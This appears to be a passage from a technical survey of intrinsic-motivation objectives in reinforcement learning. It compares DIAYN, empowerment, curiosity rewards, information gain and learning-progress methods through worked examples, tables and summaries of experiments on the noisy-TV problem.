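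*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* tests DIAYN in a world with five states, two equally likely skills and a hidden bit. From the start state, the action READ leads to one of two states, depending on the bit. Each of the other two actions leads to its own state and reveals nothing about the bit. After its first action, the agent stays in the state it reached forever, although all three actions remain available.

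The highest possible score is 1 bit for telling the skills apart plus α × 1.58 bits for choosing evenly among three actions. The agent can reach it by giving each skill its own uninformative state and then acting at random. The two skills must never share a first action, or an observer would sometimes confuse them. At most one skill can therefore use READ, and since the agent draws each skill half the time, the chance of reading the bit is at most ½ and can be zero.

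Anyone guessing the bit from the agent's record would be wrong at least a quarter of the time, and half the time if neither skill used READ. This happens because DIAYN gives no extra reward for reaching a state that carries information about the world. Noise isn't the cause, since all three actions are deterministic.

We can also try two skills in the five-state example for the occupancy principle, where the agent can either reveal the bit or take a random draw. To be distinguishable, one skill must always reveal the bit and the other must always take the draw. The agent then learns the bit half the time, compared with one third of the time under the occupancy principle with equal weights.

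DIAYN is a good choice for building a set of skills for later tasks. The designer must choose the number of skills, which also limits the reward. With four skills, the first term can be at most 2 bits, however much control the agent has.

### The objectives compared

The table gives scores in bits for an agent that stays in one room. The agent presses the buttons equally often, except that it presses them in a fixed rotation for predictive information and presses one button per skill for the first skill score. The second skill score adds action entropy with α = 1 and is the best total for one press.

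| Objective | Control room | Noise room | Mixed room | Dead-button room | Clock room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next state, given the present one | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-run state-occupancy entropy | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Maximum occupancy, β = 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Action entropy only, β = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Penalised randomness, β = −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Predictive information, one step | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
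| Empowerment | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of controllable features | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four skills, α = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four skills, α = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

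## Comparing with the noisy-TV problem in curiosity

An agent can also get stuck watching static because its designer rewarded it for curiosity. The scores in the last table are calculated from known transition probabilities, whereas a curiosity reward is meant for an agent that is still learning them. The agent behaves in much the same way in both cases, but the causes and fixes differ.

### From boredom to television

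Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described an agent with a *world model*, a network that learns to predict the agent's next input from its current input and action. In earlier work he had rewarded such an agent whenever its model made a wrong prediction. The agent would seek out situations it could not yet predict, and as the model learned from them and its errors shrank, the agent would get "bored" and move on.

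Schmidhuber realised that this plan fails in a world that is partly random. Predictions about the random parts stay wrong, so the agent keeps earning reward there even though its model has nothing more to learn. He proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of error. A second network, the confidence module, estimates how large the model's error will be in each situation, and the agent's reward is the drop in that estimate after each observation.

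He tested this in a world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to 10 times faster than when the agent explored at random. He did not report a comparison with an agent given the old reward for raw error.

The noisy TV was a later thought experiment about a television that changes channels at random. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for their squared error in predicting features of the next image. They tested this reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. One version of the agent outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, without any reward for points. Noise caused no visible trouble in the games, so Burda and colleagues built such a television to test the effect of noise.

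The test used a simulated maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the room farthest from the goal. The agent could walk forwards, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned one point for reaching the goal. Agents rewarded only for the goal never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. These agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, so the result may not apply to agents driven by curiosity alone.

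"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" tested two kinds of image features, one from a fixed random network and the other from an inverse model, which predicts the agent's action from the observations before and after it. An inverse model can normally leave out static because static doesn't help it predict the action. Here the agent triggers the noise itself, so the features may keep the random result because it helps identify the action.

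### Why the reward never runs out

Suppose that, for a given state and action, the next state has probabilities p(s') and the agent's model predicts q(s'). The average surprise is

−Σ p(s') log₂ q(s') = −Σ p(s') log₂ p(s') + Σ p(s') log₂ [p(s')/q(s')]

The last term measures how wrong the model is, and it falls to zero as q approaches p. The other term on the right is the entropy of the outcome, which learning can't reduce. If the reward is squared error instead of surprise, the part that learning can't reduce is the variance of the outcome.

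For example, suppose a screen can show 16 pictures, and a model starts with a count of one for each picture and adds one whenever that picture appears. If the screen always shows the same picture, the surprise is 4 bits at first, 1.24 bits after ten viewings and 0.20 bits after a hundred. If the screen picks pictures at random, the average surprise also starts at 4 bits, rises very slightly because chance differences in the early counts skew the model's predictions, then settles back to 4 bits.

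Once the agent's model is perfect, its expected surprise is H(S'|A), the uncontrollable variety, whereas the entropy of the next state doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. A curious agent, which is rewarded for surprise, therefore stops earning reward in the control room once it knows what the buttons do, while an agent rewarded for entropy still earns 2 bits per press there. Both keep earning 4 bits per press in the noise room, so after enough training the curious agent's entire reward comes from noise.

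*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* proves that looking further ahead doesn't help an agent rewarded for surprise. At any discount factor below 1, the agent never inspects the alarm machine, because the coin tosses on the display keep surprising it.

Curiosity can go wrong even in a deterministic world. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a hidden part of the state can have the same effect as randomness. If an agent's model were too simple to learn the order of the phases in the clock room, the agent would find the clock as attractive as static. An entropy objective calculated from the true transition probabilities doesn't have this problem.

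The two kinds of agent also have different reasons to stay alive. An occupancy-maximising agent avoids death because a dead agent has no choice of actions. Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so their curiosity-driven agents treated dying as one more transition. The agents still avoided dying because it returned them to the beginning of the game, which they could already predict.

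### Rewarding only what the agent can learn

The usual repair is to split the agent's uncertainty in two. Let Θ stand for the unknown rules of the world. Then

H(S'|A) = I(Θ;S'|A) + H(S'|A,Θ)

The left side is the agent's uncertainty about what an action will do. The first term on the right is the learnable part, called *expected information gain*, which is the amount by which the agent expects its next observation to reduce its uncertainty about the rules. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the rules. Empowerment involves the same kind of subtraction, but it measures information about the action instead of the rules.

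A bent coin has both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the agent considers every probability of heads, from 0 to 1, equally likely. The first toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the agent knew the probability of heads, an average of 0.72 bits would remain, so the expected information gain is 0.28 bits. The gain falls to 0.20 bits for the second toss and 0.15 for the third, and continues towards zero. The average surprise never falls below 0.72 bits.

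If the agent starts with a list of N possible worlds, its total expected information gain can't exceed log₂ N bits, so the reward eventually runs out. An observation that has the same probability distribution in every possible world gives no information gain.

Some other rewards for changes in belief can mislead an agent even though they don't reward noise. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* gives an example with four hidden bits, which make 16 equally likely worlds. One action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one at a time, and the agent never learns the fourth. The table compares four rewards, without discounting.

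| Reward for a change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Brier: squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger: squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute: sizes of the changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |

The absolute reward is the easiest to check. Each world starts with a probability of 1/16. Learning all four bits at once raises one probability to 1 and lowers the other 15 to zero, a total change of 1.88. Learning a single bit rules out half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the rest, a total change of 1, and the agent can do this three times for a total of 3. The reward for one update can never exceed 2, however much the update reveals, so the agent earns more by learning three bits one at a time than by learning all four at once.

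Discounting makes the later stages worth less, but the staged option still earns more under the absolute reward if the discount factor is above about 0.56, and under the Hellinger reward if it is above about 0.85. The full answer earns more under information gain and the Brier reward at every discount factor. Without discounting, the total expected reward under these two measures is the same whether the agent learns a given set of facts at once or in stages.

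### Measuring learning progress

To calculate information gain exactly, an agent needs a probability for every possible world, which is rarely practical when its observations are camera images. Rewarding *learning progress*, a measured improvement in the model's predictions, takes less computation.

A reward for reducing prediction error would encourage an agent to watch static if it compared the error on the same frame before and after training on it. Suppose a pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the model predicts 0.5. The pixel turns out to be 1, and training moves the prediction to 0.55. The error on that frame falls from 0.5 to 0.45, but the model is no better at predicting the next frame.

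Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid this with a method called *learning progress monitoring*. One network predicts the next observation. A second network, the error model, learns from recent errors how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The reward is

r = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

Both errors come from observations that the model had not yet trained on. On static, the two errors are equal on average and the reward is close to zero. Where the model is learning, halving its error gives a reward of ln 2, about 0.69, however large the error was.

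Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that an idealised version of this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the observation with the larger reward has the larger gain.

The idea comes from research suggesting that people monitor their own learning progress. In Modirshanechi and colleagues' experiment, however, a drive for novelty better explained people's choices among the random images.

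### Tests with two kinds of noise

Hou and colleagues tested noise that is always present and noise that an action triggers. In their first experiment, which used images of handwritten digits, a 0 always led to the same 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Under learning progress monitoring, the reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps.

AMA, a rival method, subtracts the model's estimate of the noise from its prediction error. Its rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then they would have drawn an agent to the random digit over the other one. Another method, EDT, rewards observations that seem far from those the agent remembers, and it never stopped favouring the random digits.

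The second experiment used a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable positions and no reward for reaching a goal. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed new random pixels at every step. In another, doing nothing replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Over ten runs, learning progress monitoring visited the most positions in both, averaging 1,434 and 1,340. Without noise, EDT was slightly ahead with 1,276. Hou and colleagues write that their method came first in all three versions, but their averages imply that it visited about 1,269 positions in the maze without noise.

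The third experiment used a car in a valley, with an extra control that froze the car and replaced its sensor readings with random numbers. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and measured the share that each agent visited.

| Method | What it rewards | Without noise | With triggered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | Improvement in predictions | 76.5% | 67.0% |
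| Ensemble | Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | Distance from remembered observations | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME | Distance between successive states, scaled up by a bonus | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation | Error in imitating a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse-model features | Error in predicting those features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

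Learning progress monitoring lost the least exploration to noise, but four other methods explored more without noise. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is also uncertain, because there were only five runs and its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points. The method based on inverse-model features lost the most, as one might expect when the agent triggers the noise itself.

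Across three Atari games, each run with and without triggered photographs as noise, learning progress monitoring had the best score in four of the six cases. Noise lowered its scores by less than 5% in two games and barely changed its score in the third. EME had the best score in *Space Invaders* without noise but scored zero with noise. Together, these experiments are good evidence that rewarding learning progress keeps an agent exploring in a noisy world, but weaker evidence that it is the best way to explore without noise.

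Results from one noisy environment do not always carry over to another. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested agents in an environment with a television they could switch on. The television greatly reduced the number of states visited by an agent rewarded for prediction error, but hardly affected AMA. In the car experiment, however, noise cut AMA's coverage by 60%.

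Random network distillation can also reward an agent for watching static. It once seemed safe because the fixed network that the agent learns to imitate always gives the same output for the same image, so the target has no randomness. But each new frame of static is an unfamiliar image, so the imitation can keep failing. In a maze where the agent carried a television with it, *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that this method gave its highest rewards for watching the television.

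A newer test in *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) makes the difference between these rewards easier to see. The world is a 30 by 30 grid, and each cell has a screen of 200 binary pixels. Each cell in the left half always shows the same picture, while those in the right half show a new random picture at each visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's error on the left half. A model that predicted ½ for every pixel would have an error of ½√200, or about 7.07.

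The agent rewarded for raw prediction error soon stopped visiting the left half, and its model ended with an error of 7.11, so it had learned nothing useful about the predictable pictures. Random wandering gave an error of 2.35, and rewarding the one-step drop in error gave a worse 2.94. Bhaskara and Wang think this happened because a single observation is unreliable. They measured the drop on the same picture the model had just trained on, so the agent may also have earned reward for static, as in the example with one pixel. Schmidhuber's version used an estimate learned from many observations, which might have done better.

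Bhaskara and Wang's method trains a second network to estimate the error that will remain in each cell after training. The reward is the current error minus this estimate. The method's final error was 1.86, the lowest of any method that had to learn which cells were noisy. An agent that knew the true noise level everywhere reached 1.74. Random network distillation had an error of 2.22 when its input was the agent's position and 6.84 when its input was the screen, so its resistance to noise depended on whether the noise was in its input. The test covers only one small world with five runs, and random wandering does unusually well there because nothing blocks the agent's way.

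### Separating learnable from controllable

Learnable things need not be controllable, and the agent may already know everything about the things it controls. Consider four cases:

- A *new lever* lights a red lamp in one position and a green lamp in the other. The agent doesn't know which is which and considers both arrangements equally likely.
- An *unstudied tide* is high or low at each visit, according to one of two fixed timetables. The timetables disagree about every visit, and the agent considers them equally likely.
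- A *familiar light switch* turns a lamp on or off, and the agent knows which position does which.
- *Static* shows one of 16 patterns at random.

The agent chooses each position of the lever and the switch half the time. We can now combine the two ways of splitting uncertainty:

H(S') = I(A;S') + I(Θ;S'|A) + H(S'|A,Θ)

Under the agent's own model, total variety is the sum of the control the agent knows how to use, what it can still learn, and irreducible noise.

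| Case | Total variety | Known control | Learnable | Irreducible noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New lever, first use | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| New lever, later uses | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Unstudied tide, first visit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Unstudied tide, later visits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Familiar switch | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
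| Static | 4 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |

A reward for the entropy of the next state counts total variety, so the agent prefers static. A reward for surprise counts the last two columns, so the agent tries the lever and the tide once each but always prefers static to both. Information gain counts only the learnable column. Empowerment counts known control. If we calculate it from a correct model, it is 1 bit for the lever even before the first use, because the lever already works.

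The lever and the tide each have one bit that the agent can learn from a single observation. Information gain therefore values them equally beforehand, although only the lever's bit gives the agent control once learned. Empowerment has the opposite weakness, because an agent that compares one-step empowerment in its own model will use the switch and ignore the lever, as with the two panels of buttons.

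Information gain and learning progress are therefore the right fixes for an agent meant to find out how its world works, but not for an objective meant to reward having options. They would stop rewarding static, but they would also give no reward for the familiar switch, and an agent that had learned everything about its world would have no reason to prefer one action to another. Empowerment also gives no reward for static, but it continues to reward the switch after the agent has nothing left to learn.
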